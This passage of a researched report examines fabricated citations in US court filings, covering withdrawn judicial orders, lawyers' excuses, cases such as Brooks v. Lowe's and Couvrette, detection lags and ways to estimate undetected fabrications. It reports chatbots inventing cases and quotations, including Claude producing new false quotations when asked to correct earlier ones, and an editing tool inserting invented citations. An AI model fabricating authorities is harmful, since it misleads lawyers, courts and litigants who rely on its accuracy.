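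The judges had a stake in this explanation, because it attributes the error to a filing mistake instead of their own reading. Neither explained how an unreviewed draft got onto the docket or said whether he had read it first. If the explanation is true, the episodes are evidence about what happens when chambers skip review, but they don't show how often clerks catch false citations in drafts they do review.

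The usual cite-check would also have missed some of these errors. It should catch a quotation that does not appear in the cited decision, and perhaps a wrong outcome. But someone has to compare the draft with the case file to find that a defendant never said the words attributed to him, or that a person named in the order has nothing to do with the case.

Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently, and his staff print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final draft. Printing the cases would reveal a nonexistent one almost at once. The second clerk is the better safeguard against errors like those in his July order, if that clerk reads the case file instead of relying on the first clerk's summary. Neals put his ban on AI research in writing and said he had strengthened his review procedure, but gave no details.

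Both judges removed the faulty orders from public view because they feared that people, especially those without lawyers, would cite them. Grassley asked them to put the originals back on the docket. Wingate refused, though a copy of his survives as an exhibit to a motion. Clearly marking each order as withdrawn would have avoided most of the risk that people would cite it and left the errors open to inspection. Neither judge publicly explained the role of AI until they answered Grassley, about three months after withdrawing the orders.

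## Why the drafting lawyers' own review failed

Neals and Wingate each said that an early draft had reached the docket without the usual review. Lawyers often give judges similar explanations for their own filings. The remedy depends on which step failed. For example, banning chatbots would not make a partner open the cases his staff cite.

| What failed | Earlier examples | What would have exposed the error |
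| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody checked | Reeves's additions in *Johnson*; Leslie's draft order in *Payne* | Looking up each case in a legal database |
| An AI tool did the checking | Schwartz in *Mata*; Feldman in *Flycatcher*; Mostafavi in *Noland* | The same lookup, done by a person |
| The signer relied on a colleague | LoDuca in *Mata*; both firms in *Lacey* | Asking who had opened the cases |
| The lawyer looked for signs that a case existed but did not read it | Feldman's searches for decisions that cited it | Reading the passage |
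| The wrong version went out | *Montes*, according to the plaintiff's lawyers | Comparing the filed version with the final one |

### The excuses that journalists collected

Two news sites have reviewed lawyers' explanations, both starting from Charlotin's list. 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* used court records from dozens of cases in which a lawyer had formally explained or apologised. Its reporters also contacted sanctioned lawyers, but few replied. Ars Technica's *You won't believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted for using AI* (Belanger, 2025) covered 23 cases, all of which ended in sanctions. 404 Media's method leaves out lawyers who offered no explanation, and Ars Technica's leaves out those whose explanation spared them a sanction. The two reviews may also share cases.

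404 Media found that lawyers most often blamed their assistants. At least seven of the accounts it prints involve someone else's draft or research. An Indiana lawyer with three days to file gave the work to a paralegal and had no time to review it carefully. A Florida lawyer who was handling an appeal for free and had little appellate experience paid a freelance paralegal to help draft the brief. Others mentioned vertigo, malware or the death of a spouse. Belanger also lists excuses such as hacking, a lost login and the difficulty of switching between windows on a computer.

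Some of these accounts are probably true. ABA Journal reports that one judge imposed no fine because of a lawyer's tragic personal circumstances. But most of them explain only part of what happened. Lawyers in Michigan said their internet connection failed as a midnight deadline approached. That may be why they skipped their usual verification, but they had already let an AI tool write descriptions of cases into the brief. An assistant's draft explains where a false citation came from, but not why the lawyer signed the filing without looking it up.

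As in *Mata*, the explanations are also self-serving, and often nobody can check them. One Louisiana lawyer said she had verified her citations with an AI-assisted Westlaw product, but she could not give the court the research history because the lawyer who had produced the citations was under suspension.

### A law clerk's warning in Brooks v. Lowe's

Herbert Brooks sued the hardware chain Lowe's after he tripped over a security cable in a Louisiana store. Before trial, his lawyer, Paul Wilkins, asked the judge to keep several facts from the jury, including the $1.26 million Brooks had won in an earlier injury suit. Edwards (2026), in *Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers LLC*, describes finding a sweeping statement of law in the motion, supported by two doubtful citations. He read one of the cases, *Tompkins v. Cyr*, and found that the cited page was about sanctions and that the case contained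 neither the rule nor the words Wilkins had quoted.

Edwards then checked other citations. In all, he found seven quotations that do not appear in the decisions cited for them. Two were wrong by a single word, such as "policy" where the court had written "purpose". All the cases were real, so checking only that they existed would not have caught these errors.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026) reproduces the 18 May sanctions order, which recounts Wilkins's explanation. He had generated the brief with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. A law clerk reviewing the draft found invented quotations, so Wilkins told Claude about the errors and asked it to correct them. Claude produced more false material, and he filed the new version without reading it. Edwards praised his candour but fined him $1,000, and found his trust in the second version "difficult to fathom"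 because he "affirmatively knew the risks".

The human check had worked, but the rewrite undid it. Correcting a quotation requires the text of the decision. The law clerk had presumably just opened those decisions and could have copied the right words. A chatbot without the text can only write another plausible sentence. Wilkins has promised that "a human with a law degree" will make a final check of every citation and quotation before filing, which puts the check after the last rewrite.

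David Bernstein, an associate at the law firm Buchalter, did his own research for a filing in an Oregon trademark case, then used AI to polish the text, which ABA Journal's *Buchalter escapes sanctions after associate who used AI for 'wordsmithing' takes blame* calls "wordsmithing." According to JDJournal (2025), the tool inserted invented citations during this editing, and he did not check the result.

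### Unlicensed writers and lawyers who did not vet them

The Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026) describes a California immigration firm where no lawyer checked citations. Unlicensed law graduates wrote the legal arguments and chose the authorities, and Mike Sethi signed the briefs. He and his colleague William Rounds told the judges that they "do not normally vet citations" in their writers' drafts, which the judges called "an extraordinary confession".

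The firm banned AI and told its writers to check their own citations, so the only person responsible for finding an invented case was the writer who had included it. Sethi's opening brief cited two nonexistent cases and attributed two quotations to decisions that do not contain them. The judges found more nonexistent cases in his briefs for other clients. One of these, "Eduardo v. Garland", appears in two briefs with the same volume and page. Somebody probably copied it from one brief into the other, though a chatbot may have produced it twice.

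A supervisor did not prevent the same failure in Arizona. The U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona recounts that a law firm sent a freelance brief writer a court's warning about AI and nonexistent cases, and had her acknowledge it. She then submitted her draft to a lawyer at the firm who supervised its freelance writers. In what appears to be the same case, 404 Media quotes the judge as finding that most of the authorities in the brief were "either fabricated, misleading, or unsupported". The filing lawyer answered that she and the supervisor had relied on the writer's "professionalism and prior performance". Apparently, nobody at the firm had opened the cases.

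### Checking that a case exists

A lawyer who learns from *Mata* only that chatbots invent cases may stop checking once a case turns up in a database. Confirming that a case exists is increasingly inadequate. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a Fifth Circuit warning that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law. The Ninth Circuit thinks these errors may harm the profession more in the long run than invented cases, because they are more likely to go unnoticed.

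When Sethi tried to correct his brief, he replaced "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder" with real decisions that had similar names, *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*, but neither supported the brief's claims. The brief had cited "Eduardo" to show that reports on conditions in a country can support an asylum seeker's fear of persecution. *Udo* mentions such reports once, describing those in an earlier case as having "little probative value". *Lai* did not support the sentence that cited it, even though Sethi also changed a word in that sentence.

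Sethi and Rounds said they believed the replacements gave some support, "however marginal". But the judges concluded that the two lawyers had looked for the nearest real names to hide where the false ones came from. If the judges are right, the lawyers were concealing an error, and a better checking procedure would not have stopped them.

### The draft that should not have gone out

Derence Fivehouse, a retired Air Force colonel and former civilian attorney for the Air Force, sued the Defense Department when its health programme stopped covering GLP-1 drugs for some retirees. Law360's *Prosecutor Resigns, Judge Shows Slide Deck On AI Errors* reports that he represented himself because those affected had only 30 days to react. The government's lawyer was Rudy Renfer, an assistant US attorney who had practised for about 30 years.

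FindLaw reports that Fivehouse noticed that Renfer's brief did not read like the sources it cited. He looked up the sources, could not find some of the quoted words, and told the court in his reply. Self-represented litigants account for most of the fabrications on the US part of Charlotin's list, but Fivehouse was representing himself when he detected these. Because he has legal training, his success is weak evidence that others without a lawyer could do the same.

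*Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina, identifies eight false passages, all attributed to three real appeal decisions. One citation pointed to page 296 of a decision that ends on page 295.

Renfer first blamed the "inadvertent filing of an unfinalized draft document" and offered the version he said he had meant to file. He did not mention AI in that explanation or in the prepared statement he read at a hearing on 10 March 2026. When Magistrate Judge Robert Numbers then took him through the false passages, Renfer said that on 22 December he had accidentally saved another document over his draft, "panicked", and used AI to catch up. He said he "could have sworn" he had edited the result.

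Numbers did not believe that Renfer had needed to panic. Renfer filed the brief on 23 December, a week before the 30 December deadline. He could have searched all three decisions for the quoted words in nine minutes, at three minutes each.

The lost draft may not explain another false quotation. The judge's earlier order, which The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces, lists it in a different filing by Renfer, number 79 on the docket. Fivehouse filed the motion Renfer was answering, number 82, on 9 December. Courts normally number papers as they arrive, so number 79 probably reached the court about two weeks before Renfer lost his draft. It is unknown whether AI produced that quotation.

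The Justice Department fired Renfer the day after the hearing, according to news reports that Numbers cites. Numbers publicly reprimanded him and imposed no fine.

Judges sometimes accept that a lawyer filed the wrong text. Law360's *Atty Avoids Sanctions After Adding AI Hallucinations To Brief* (2025) describes a brief by Kathryn Curry, a California lawyer, that contained two citations invented by ChatGPT. By her account, the error occurred while she was teaching her daughter, an eighth-grader, why AI can be dangerous. A magistrate judge recommended a $5,000 sanction, but the district judge believed her and rejected the sanction. Saved versions of the document would help in a dispute like Renfer's because they could show whether a corrected draft existed before the filing date.

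### Automation bias and four other explanations

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without the checking one would otherwise do. It is hard to prove that a lawyer would otherwise have checked, because that requires knowing how the same lawyer treats citations from a person. LoDuca did not read the cases Schwartz gave him, and Sethi did not vet his writers' citations. In *Lacey*, Vahedy did not know that AI had helped to produce the outline he trusted. All three lawyers were relying on other people's work, so automation bias could explain only the conduct of whoever took the citations from the chatbot.

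Wilkins is the best candidate for a lawyer who trusted an AI more than he would have trusted a person. According to a news report carried by Zeta, the sanctions order says that he believed the AI's output was accurate. He arranged for a person to check Claude's first draft but not its second. But a partner who finds errors in a junior lawyer's draft may well mark them, send the draft back, and file the revised version without checking it again. That works tolerably with a junior lawyer, who will open the case to correct a quotation. Wilkins may therefore have trusted Claude only as much as he would have trusted a person.

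Time pressure better explains why lawyers turn to a chatbot than why they don't check the result. *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that three lawyers apologised in May 2026 for invented quotations in a motion that one of them had drafted with Claude because of "tight time constraints". But Renfer had a week left. In a Texas case on 404 Media's list, probably *Elizondo*, the law clerk who used AI wrongly believed that the response was due that day. A court can verify a filing deadline from the docket.

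Schwartz's ignorance of the tools' limits was plausible in March 2023. Such ignorance has become less plausible each year, but lawyers still claim it. Law360's *Louisiana Atty Takes Responsibility For AI Usage Snafu* (2026) reports that John Walker, a Louisiana lawyer, swore in February 2026 that he had not appreciated the risk that ChatGPT would invent cases. Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) quotes Carla Wale, a law librarian, who is surprised that people are still doing this after so much news coverage. Walker may be telling the truth, but knowing about the risk did not protect others. Wilkins's law clerk had shown him false quotations, and Curry was explaining the danger to her daughter.

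Poor supervision is a good explanation for the failed reviews at the Arizona firm and Sethi's firm. It cannot explain the failures of lawyers who draft and file alone, as Feldman did. About half of the firms Pfefferkorn counted were solo practices.

The remaining explanation is carelessness that predates AI. When Edwards listed the errors in Brooks's motion, he cited a 2003 appeals ruling that upheld a sanction against a lawyer for misquoting decisions. Lowe's later told him that Wilkins's whole firm had an "unchecked habit of misstating law, misquoting, and misleading multiple courts", according to Mealey's *Lowes Wants AI Sanction Order Expanded To Entire Firm, Citing 'Systemic Issues'* (2026). That is an opponent's accusation, and one of the two lawyers facing sanctions asked the court to ignore it.

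The look-back review in *Johnson* is better evidence. It suggests that the group's weak checking did little visible harm until Reeves took citations from ChatGPT. For lawyers who relied on colleagues, the most convincing explanation is that they reviewed drafts no worse than before, but the drafts had become much more likely to contain fabricated citations. This fits Feldman and Mostafavi less well, because they added a check, but one that could not catch fabrications.

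Each explanation predicts something that researchers could look for:

| Main cause | What the evidence should show |
| --- | --- |
| Automation bias | Within one brief, the lawyer opened fewer of the cases that came from a chatbot than of those that came from people |
| Time pressure | The same lawyers file more false citations close to a deadline than well before it |
| Ignorance | Lawyers stop after training or a first warning |
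| Poor supervision | Errors fall when a second person has to open every case |
| Older carelessness | The lawyers' filings from before chatbots contain similar rates of misquotation and wrong page numbers |

Legal databases record what a lawyer looked up, so their research histories would help test whether automation bias explains the failed reviews. The review in *Johnson* can't show whether the carelessness predates generative AI, because it started with filings from April 2023. Ignorance is probably not the whole explanation, since repeat offenders such as Feldman and Kathleen Wilson filed more false authorities after a court had confronted them.

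Court files alone cannot show why the lawyers' review failed, because lawyers whose review worked never appear in them. Suppose that half of the lawyers caught with false citations had filed in a rush. If half of all briefs are rushed, rushing made no difference, but if only a tenth are, a rushed brief is nine times as likely to contain a false citation. Fortune (2025) calls the known cases "outliers" among lawyers who use AI, which is probably right, but comparing them with other lawyers requires data that an experiment could supply. Researchers would give lawyers the same brief with planted false citations, tell some that a colleague wrote it and others that a chatbot did, vary the time allowed, and record who looks up the cases.

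### Lawyers who found the error first

The clearest example of an honest self-report is *United States v. Simmons*, which Numbers cites in his *Fivehouse* order. An assistant federal public defender acknowledged "of her own initiative" that her sentencing memorandum contained cases invented by AI, and the court let her file a corrected one. The ruling came from the same federal district as Renfer's hearing and on the same day, 10 March 2026.

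It is hard to find cases in which the drafting lawyers caught their own errors, disclosed them and fully corrected them. Watkins said that he had found his own errors in the middle of the night, but the replacement he sent to the judge still contained false quotations. Crabill noticed the problem before his hearing and said nothing. Buchalter "swiftly reported the issue", according to JDJournal, but that doesn't show that the firm discovered it first.

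Rounds found the two nonexistent cases in the *LNU* brief himself, after the government's lawyers had responded to it without mentioning them. Sethi then described them to the court as "typographical errors", and neither lawyer corrected the two false quotations. At oral argument, Rounds denied three times that anyone had used AI before conceding it was "possible".

Honest self-reports are almost certainly more common than the record suggests, because a quiet correction seldom leads to a written ruling. According to Slashdot's *'AI Slop' in Court Filings*, the volunteers who supply Charlotin's list set alerts for phrases such as "fabricated cases" and look for opinions in which judges scold lawyers. A polite correction would not trigger those alerts. In another of his cases, Sethi's notice said only that the brief "contains errors in two of the case citations", which gave readers no reason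 to suspect AI.

Some lawyers also keep quiet about an invented case because they expect to get away with it. Judges do reward candour. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, Elrod (2026) found that a lawyer had used AI for much or all of a reply brief. The court fined the lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. But she was already facing an order to show cause. A lawyer who alone knows about an invented case has to weigh the certain embarrassment of admitting it against the chance that nobody will ever check.

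In *LNU*, the false citations had a good chance of going undetected. The government had missed them, and both sides had asked the court to decide the case without oral argument. The judges refused, so Rounds had to reread the brief to prepare, and he found the two invented cases.

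## How late detection came, and what may never be caught

Like Rounds, who had an oral argument to prepare for, most detectors had a reason to open the cases by a certain date.

The table lists the main cases roughly from shortest to longest detection lag, with the least certain at the end. Lags are in days from the first false filing unless another unit is given. "At most" means the lag is counted to the first dated notice, though the detector may have known earlier.

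| Case | Detector | First false filing | Detection lag | Until the court knew | Until the ruling | Stage when the court learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Lacey* | Special master | 14 April 2025 | At most 4 hours | Same | 21 | Privilege dispute pending |
| *Flycatcher* | Another defendant's lawyers | 20 June 2025 | At most 2 | 6 | 230 | Motion to dismiss pending |
| *Prince Global* | Opposing lawyers | 9 April 2026 | At most 7 | At most 9 | Unknown | Emergency motion |
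| *Johnson* | Opposing lawyers | 7 May 2025 | At most 8 | 8 | 77 | Discovery motions pending |
| *Mata* | Opposing lawyers | 1 March 2023 | At most 14 | 14 | 113 | Motion to dismiss pending |
| *Elizondo* | Court | 22 May 2025 | At most 28 | Same | 62 | Motion to dismiss pending |
| *Withers* | Court | 5 November 2025 | At most 35 | Same | 215 | Summary judgment pending |
| *Couvrette* | Opposing lawyers | 31 January 2025 | At most 63 | 63 | 315 | Summary judgment pending |
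| *Dec* | Court | 24 September 2025 | At most 153 | Same | 187 | Oral argument on appeal |
| *Shahid* | Losing party | October 2023 or later | Under 10 months | Under 10 months | Under 21 months | After a signed order |
| *Torres Campos* | Losing party | 2024, day unknown | Probably over 316 | Over 316 | Over 532 | After a signed order |
| *Payne* | Georgia Supreme Court | Unknown | Unknown | Over 187 | Over 235 | After a signed order |
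| *Noland* | Court | Unknown | Under 780 | Same | Under 780 | Appeal, before argument |
| *LNU* | Filing lawyer | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Appeal, before argument |
| *ByoPlanet* | Unknown | Unknown, by 25 April 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | At least 81 | Motions to dismiss pending |

When another party's lawyers caught a fabrication in a pending motion, they did so within 14 days in every case except *Couvrette*. Fabrications that reached a signed order lasted for months. Part of that difference is to be expected, because a false citation gets into an order only if nobody catches it while the motion is pending.

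Rulings came much later than detection. The *Mata* ruling came 99 days after Avianca's reply, and the *Couvrette* ruling came 252 days after the defendants' warning. Charlotin's list dates each case by its ruling, so a graph of the list is a poor guide to when lawyers filed the false citations or when anyone noticed them.

### Deadlines and reading schedules

Opposing lawyers usually report a false citation in the next brief they are due to file. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Deflection in the Face of AI Hallucinations Ends in Rule 11 Sanctions* describes *Boston v. Williams*, an injury suit against the comedian Katt Williams, where the defendants reported inaccurate and nonexistent cases in a reply brief on 13 August 2025. Fivehouse also raised the problem in his reply, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina. The delay between a false citation and the report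 of it mostly reflects the time allowed for the brief.

A court may not read a motion until long after it is filed, when the court takes up the motion or prepares for argument. It can also find a false citation well before it says so. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania recounts that the judge found false citations in a motion by the company IBSpot.com and began drafting an order to show cause. The judge then held the order back to see whether the other side's lawyers would also cite false authority. They filed on 18 November 2025 with accurate citations and pointed out one quotation in IBSpot's motion that did not exist. Someone reading only the docket would wrongly credit those lawyers with the detection.

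Some sources give only the year of a filing. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware federal court discovered AI-generated authorities in a brief filed the year before the court imposed sanctions, so the gap between filing and ruling could be anywhere from a few days to almost two years.

### The safe harbor and private letters

The safe harbor can delay when the court learns of a fabrication. An opponent who finds an invented case on day 10 and serves a sanctions motion on day 14 normally cannot file that motion until day 35. The opponent could raise the fabrication sooner in a brief, but may wait in the hope of recovering fees.

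It can also hide an earlier offence. Rodriguez imagines a lawyer who withdraws his false citations within the 21 days, receives no penalty, and later files another brief with more of them. If the court learns only about the later brief, the recorded lag starts from that filing.

The formal safe harbor does not apply when the court acts on its own. In *Lipe v. Albuquerque Public Schools* (2025), the judge sanctioned a lawyer even though she had filed a notice correcting her citations and argued that she had acted "in the spirit of the safe harbor provision".

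When a lawyer privately warns an opponent about false citations, the court learns of them even later, or never. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* describes an unnamed lawyer who found false citations in an opponent's brief and offered him the chance to correct it. He replied that he would seek sanctions against her if the accusation was false. About a week later, he replaced the brief with a corrected one without saying why. Clio sells software to lawyers and does not name the case, so readers cannot check the story, but it is a plausible example of a detection that produces no ruling.

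### Couvrette v. Wisnovsky: fifteen invented cases in three briefs

Joanne Couvrette sued her two brothers for $12 million over control of the family's Oregon winery, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*. Her lead lawyer, Stephen Brigandi of San Diego, had no licence in Oregon, so Timothy Murphy, an Oregon lawyer, served as local counsel.

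Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction* takes the dates of the three briefs from the sanctions order:

| Date in 2025 | Plaintiffs' brief | Invented cases | Longest possible detection lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 31 January | Motion for summary judgment | 2 | 63 days |
| 4 April | Response to the defendants | 7 | 33 days |
| 2 May | Reply | 6 | 5 days |

According to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026), the briefs spanned five months, but these dates cover only three. The defendants named the first two invented cases in their 4 April brief, the same day the plaintiffs filed seven more. The other two lags are based on the assumption that a sanctions motion the defendants served on 7 May also covered the later briefs. If it did, the longest possible lag fell from nine weeks to five days once the defendants knew what to look for.

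Despite the warning, the plaintiffs filed a notice of corrections on 25 April that did not mention the invented cases, and a week later they cited six more. Murphy had left the briefing to Brigandi. He said he had not known about the fake authority until the defendants' lawyer emailed him on 5 May, 31 days after the accusation appeared on the docket.

Brigandi refused the proposed sanctions by letter on 21 May, and the defendants filed their motion two days later. They filed it 16 days after serving it, although the safe harbor normally requires 21, and it is unclear why the court accepted the shorter wait. Brigandi filed amended briefs, which the court called an attempted cover-up, 19 days after the motion was served, within the usual 21-day period.

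Neither Couvrette nor her lawyers answered evidence that she had used AI to draft the briefs herself, so Judge Mark Clarke found that she probably had. He dismissed the plaintiffs' claims permanently, and they appealed in July 2026.

An average lag also needs a stated unit. In this case, the longest possible lag is 63 days for the case as a whole, but it averages 34 days across the three briefs and 26 days across the fifteen invented cases.

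### ByoPlanet: seven filings after a warning

James Martin Paul, a lawyer for the disinfectant sprayer maker ByoPlanet, used ChatGPT to draft papers in eight related Florida cases, according to NexLaw's *The $86,000 AI Sanction* (2026). NexLaw, which sells AI tools to lawyers, says he received notice of false citations on 25 April 2025. He then filed seven more papers with false material, including his response to the court's order to show cause.

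Rodriguez also counts seven affected filings. According to excerpts from the order on FindLaw, Paul filed two of them on 6 May and two on 15 May, 11 and 20 days after the warning. In June the judge ordered him to fix what a headline in Law360's *Byoplanet International, LLC v. Johansson et al* calls an "AI 'Train Wreck'" in several Florida courts. The judge dismissed four federal suits in an order dated 15 July, which appears on one of the dockets two days later, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *ByoPlanet International, LLC v. Johansson* (2025).

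It is not known how long the original fabrication went undetected. The April notice must have concerned an earlier paper, perhaps one in another of the eight cases. Early detection did little good here because the lawyer kept filing after the warning. A court that learns of one false citation should therefore check the same lawyer's next papers as well as the earlier ones covered by a look-back review.

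### Why the known lags are too short

Most lags in the table are upper limits. As a group, though, known lags are probably too short, because slow detections are still missing.

Suppose lawyers file 100 fabricated citations in one month, and half are detected after one month and half after twelve. A researcher who collects the known fabrications six months after filing would find 50, all with a lag of one month, but the average lag for all 100 is 6.5 months. The researcher cannot tell from the sample that the other 50 exist, because nobody has identified them yet.

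Waiting longer helps with fabrications filed in a single month, but a list of recent rulings stays biased while the number of fabrications grows. Suppose that lawyers filed 100 fabrications in a month a year ago and 300 last month, with the same two lags. This month, 150 of the recent ones surface along with 50 of the old ones. The average lag among those 200 is

(150 × 1 + 50 × 12) ÷ 200 = 3.75 months

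although the true average has not changed. Fast detections make up three-quarters of the new cases because they come from a larger batch of filings. Charlotin's list has grown quickly, so it probably has this bias, though nobody knows how large it is.

The usual statistical method for unfinished waiting times cannot account for undiscovered fabrications. It works in a medical trial because researchers know which patients are still alive and can count the time each has survived so far, but they do not know which filings contain undiscovered fabrications. To find out, they would have to select filings by filing date, check every citation, and see which fabrications had already been reported. Fabrications that nobody ever notices have no detection date, so an average of known lags cannot include them.

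### Estimating what opponents and courts both missed

Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake, could in principle estimate how many fabricated citations go undetected. Ecologists mark one catch, release it, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Here, the two catches would be the fabrications found by opponents and those found by courts.

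The following numbers are invented. Opponents find 60 fabrications. Courts, searching independently, find 50, and 30 of these are also among the opponents' 60. Courts therefore found half of the fabrications that opponents had found. If courts find half of all fabrications, their 50 implies a total of 100:

60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100

Together the two groups found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different fabrications, so they missed 20.

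The estimate depends on two assumptions that do not hold in real cases. One is that a fabrication found by opponents is no more likely than any other to be found by the court. In practice, both are more likely to notice a nonexistent case at the centre of an argument than a small change to a real quotation, which can get past everyone. Filevine, which sells a citation checker, gives the example of *Nai v. National Asset Mortgage*, where a brief added the word "first" to a statute's time limit. The lawyers used the altered wording to argue that two years of claims were too late. The court caught the change, but a reader who did not compare the brief with the statute would have seen nothing odd.

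In a second invented example, the same 60, 50 and 30 come from a mixture of blatant and subtle errors:

| Type of error | Total | Found by opponents | Found by courts | Found by both | Missed by both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blatant | 50 | 40 | 35 | 28 | 3 |
| Subtle | 150 | 20 | 15 | 2 | 117 |
| All | 200 | 60 | 50 | 30 | 120 |

The simple formula still gives 100, but the true total is 200, and opponents and courts missed 120 instead of 20. Applying the formula to each type separately gives the correct totals, 50 blatant and 150 subtle. In practice, researchers could separate nonexistent cases from false quotations and misstated holdings, but some errors within each group would still be easier to spot than others.

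The estimate also assumes that courts search independently of opponents. In *Mata* and *Johnson*, the judge searched after the opponent had complained. Counting those cases as found by both inflates the overlap, which again makes the estimate too low. The IBSpot motion is a better example of independent detection, because the judge noticed false citations before the opponent's brief arrived. The opponent, however, flagged only one quotation.

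Private correction can have the opposite effect and make the estimate too high. When an opponent gets a brief fixed quietly, the court loses its chance to find the error, which reduces the overlap. Shared attention to blatant errors probably has the stronger effect, but there are no data to confirm this. Nobody can do the calculation properly today because no published count records who found each fabrication. If a motion is unopposed and the case settles before a judge reads it, neither group has a chance to catch any fabrications in it.

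### Searches of old filings

A search of old filings could find fabrications that opponents and courts missed. The look-back reviews in *Johnson* and *Prince Global* examined papers by lawyers already under suspicion, and neither firm reported finding another AI fabrication. The *Johnson* review found none in 330 filings, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.9%, since three divided by the sample size gives a rough upper limit at 95% confidence. That limit applies only to one group of lawyers in one set of courts.

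Liu and colleagues ran their AI checker on some briefs that lawyers had filed with state supreme courts before chatbots were in use, and found several citation errors. So ordinary mistakes can remain in the files of a state's highest court for years. This finding can't be used to estimate the rate of AI fabrications, because the briefs predate them.

Filevine ran a larger retrospective test on filings that courts had already criticised. It started with 1,314 possible cases and narrowed them to 103 federal cases in which a lawyer had submitted the filing. It then dropped 12 with sealed or inaccessible papers, nine where the court had found no AI hallucination, and 14 that its team could not locate. The remaining 68 cases contained 2,073 citations. Filevine's software verified 61.8% of them and flagged 38.2% for a lawyer to review. It classed 8.4% of all the citations, about 174, as severe.

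Filevine sensibly barred the software from searching the web, where it might have found articles about the sanctions. But it tested only filings known to be bad, with no ordinary briefs for comparison. The software flagged something in every document, but the test cannot show whether it would also flag something in a sound brief. Filevine concedes that some flags were not confirmed hallucinations, and that it did not measure how many errors the software missed or how often it raised false alarms. The test therefore cannot show how many fabrications remain in filings that no court has criticised.

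### Known cases divided by all cases

Clio calls hallucinations "extraordinarily rare" and gives what appears to be the rate of fabrications, about 0.002%, or one in 41,000. It gets this figure by dividing about 955 known US cases by the roughly 40 million US cases filed since January 2023.

A detection rate is the number of fabrications caught divided by the number filed. Clio's calculation includes only the number caught, so its 0.002% figure is not a detection rate. The figure would be the same whether opponents and courts had caught about 96% of 1,000 affected cases or 1% of 95,500.

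The result is also a poor measure of how often lawyers file fabrications. Clio acknowledges that the true number is almost certainly higher, and that the rate among AI-assisted filings would be higher too. Many lawsuits end without anyone filing a brief that cites a case, so they don't belong in the calculation. Clio sells AI drafting tools and has a commercial reason to describe the risk as manageable, while Filevine sells a checker and has a reason to suggest that any filing may hide an error.

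A useful estimate of the detection rate would need a random sample of briefs, including unopposed ones and those in cases that settled, and no known study has checked one. Suppose researchers checked 5,000 briefs and found invented cases in 50. If opponents or courts had publicly reported ten of those 50, the estimated detection rate would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 33%. At 20 citations a brief and a minute for each lookup, the work would take about 1,670 hours, not counting time to check quotations or holdings.

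Knowing how many false citations go uncaught would help judges decide how large a fine has to be. Clarke set $15,500 of the penalty in *Couvrette* using Oregon rates of $500 for each invented case and $1,000 for each false quotation. He added legal fees because a lawyer who knows the fine in advance might decide that skipping the research is worth it. For a lawyer on a fixed fee whose time is worth $575 an hour, looking up one citation costs about $9.60. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 gets 6.57% of citations wrong. At that error rate, if the only risk were a $500 fine, the lookup would pay for itself only if courts fined at least 29% of the false citations, and nobody knows whether they do.
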